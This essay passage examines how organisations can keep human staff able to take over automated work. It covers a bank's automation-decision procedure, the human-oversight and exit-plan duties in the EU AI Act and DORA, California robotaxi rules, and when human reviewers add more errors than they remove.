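A drill usually comes after the organisation has automated the work. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a procedure for deciding beforehand whether to automate a role. They work at the AI lab of Santander, a Spanish bank, and their figures are for financial services. An analyst fills in 40 fields about the role, and formulas turn most of the answers into risk scores from 0 to 1. The role must then pass five checks in order:

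1. Automation must save at least 15 percent. Otherwise people keep the work.
2. The risk of losing unwritten knowledge must be below 0.70. Otherwise people keep the work.
3. The risk to the organisation's resilience must be below 0.70. Otherwise people keep the work.
4. The regulatory risk must be below 0.70. Otherwise the AI does the work under human supervision.
5. The risk to trust must be below 0.70. Otherwise the AI assists and a person decides.

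A role that passes all five still needs human supervision if a weighted average of its four risk scores is 0.60 or more. In the paper's invented examples, entering invoices averages 0.10 and goes to the AI. Sorting out failures in the bank's live computer systems scores 0.82 for resilience, so people keep it.

The procedure makes managers consider lost knowledge before the saving goes into the budget, but it never tests whether anyone has the skill to take over. The analyst only answers yes or no to whether a manual backup exists, and the answer could be yes even if the backup is a binder nobody has opened for years. A yes lowers the resilience score by 0.10, which is enough to move a role from 0.75, where people keep it, to 0.65, where it passes.

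Another part of the formula looks backwards. The risk score for automating a role falls by about 0.17 if people in that role currently detect new kinds of threat, yet removing those people would seem to make an organisation less resilient.

The procedure also includes a warning for when AI has taken over at least 80 percent of the working time in a process, unless regulation requires a person at one of the steps. If making a loan took five equally long steps, a bank could automate four, keep a legally required supervisor for the fifth and receive no warning, even if that supervisor had forgotten how to judge a loan.

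Rodríguez Arias and colleagues took the weights from discussions among experts at the lab. They are comparing the procedure's recommendations with the outcomes of past decisions but have no results yet. They also have not measured whether two analysts would fill in the form the same way. A simple improvement would be to replace the yes-or-no question with the result of a recent drill, such as the share of a normal day's work that staff completed without the AI.

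### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used for hiring and credit scoring. Article 14 of the Act requires the makers of these systems to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority".

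Neither article sets a test of skill, and the competence they require is for overseeing the AI, not doing its work. An employer could meet the requirement to be able to stop a hiring system and still have nobody left who can assess a thousand applications. Article 14 comes closest to requiring people to do the work themselves when a system identifies people from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must then separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control.

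These duties do not apply yet. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, they start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending regulation that delayed them took effect on 27 July 2026.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers in the EU to have exit plans for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. They must test these plans sufficiently, review them periodically, and identify alternatives, which can mean moving the service to another supplier or bringing it back in-house. DORA comes closer than the AI Act to requiring fallback capacity, but it doesn't require staff to show that they can do the work by hand. A bank that can switch smoothly between AI suppliers may therefore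 comply even if none of its staff could take over the work.

California regulates robotaxis partly by results. Rules adopted in April 2026, some of which take effect later than others, require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an order, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company can meet these limits with more staff or better software, and a regulator can check the first limit by calling the company. That check is most informative during a large emergency, when many other people are calling too. Airline pilots' simulator checks test skill much more directly than anything in the AI Act or DORA.

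### If people are much worse than the AI

AI already does some work far better than people, so paying to keep people able to take over can seem pointless. It may even do harm if they interfere while the AI is working. In chess, a strong player who overrules a modern program will usually choose a worse move.

A human reviewer who is good at spotting an AI's mistakes can still add more errors than they remove. Suppose an AI makes 100,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer catches 80 of those errors but also overturns 2 percent of the correct decisions, which adds 1,998 new ones. The total rises from 100 errors to 2,018. The reviewer would do much less harm if their objections sent decisions to a second check instead of reversing them immediately.

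During the December 2025 blackout, a human check made things worse for Waymo. Its cars sent requests for a person to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its service was new. By the time of the blackout, the cars could handle most dark lights by themselves, and waiting for a person delayed some cars. Removing that check was sensible, but Waymo still needed people for other work that night, including answering the emergency hotline and retrieving cars that could not continue.

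People who take over only when the AI has failed need only do better than leaving the work undone. A planner who takes all day over delivery routes that the AI would plan in a minute can still get insulin to a pharmacy. If a mediocre human effort would be worse than waiting, as it might be in delicate surgery, the hospital should postpone the operation. People can often practise on simulators or old cases, so that their training doesn't give anyone a worse result than the AI would have.

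People can be bad at a task and still be good at noticing when it has gone wrong. A pharmacist may be hopeless at planning delivery routes, but she can tell that refrigerated drugs have arrived warm. Keeping this kind of competence costs much less than keeping a complete manual service, but somebody must still know what a good result looks like without relying on the AI.

Sometimes the objection is right. If the medicine company's AI improved until it had a 2 percent chance of a 40-hour outage each year, the first planner would save the company €9,600 a year and everyone together €28,800. Both are less than the €30,000 the planner costs, so the company should let the skill lapse. But these figures assume that pharmacies can buy urgent medicines from another wholesaler during the outage. If every wholesaler used the same AI and it failed everywhere at once, the loss per hour could be many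 times larger, and a few planners would be well worth their cost, though no single wholesaler would see that in its own accounts.
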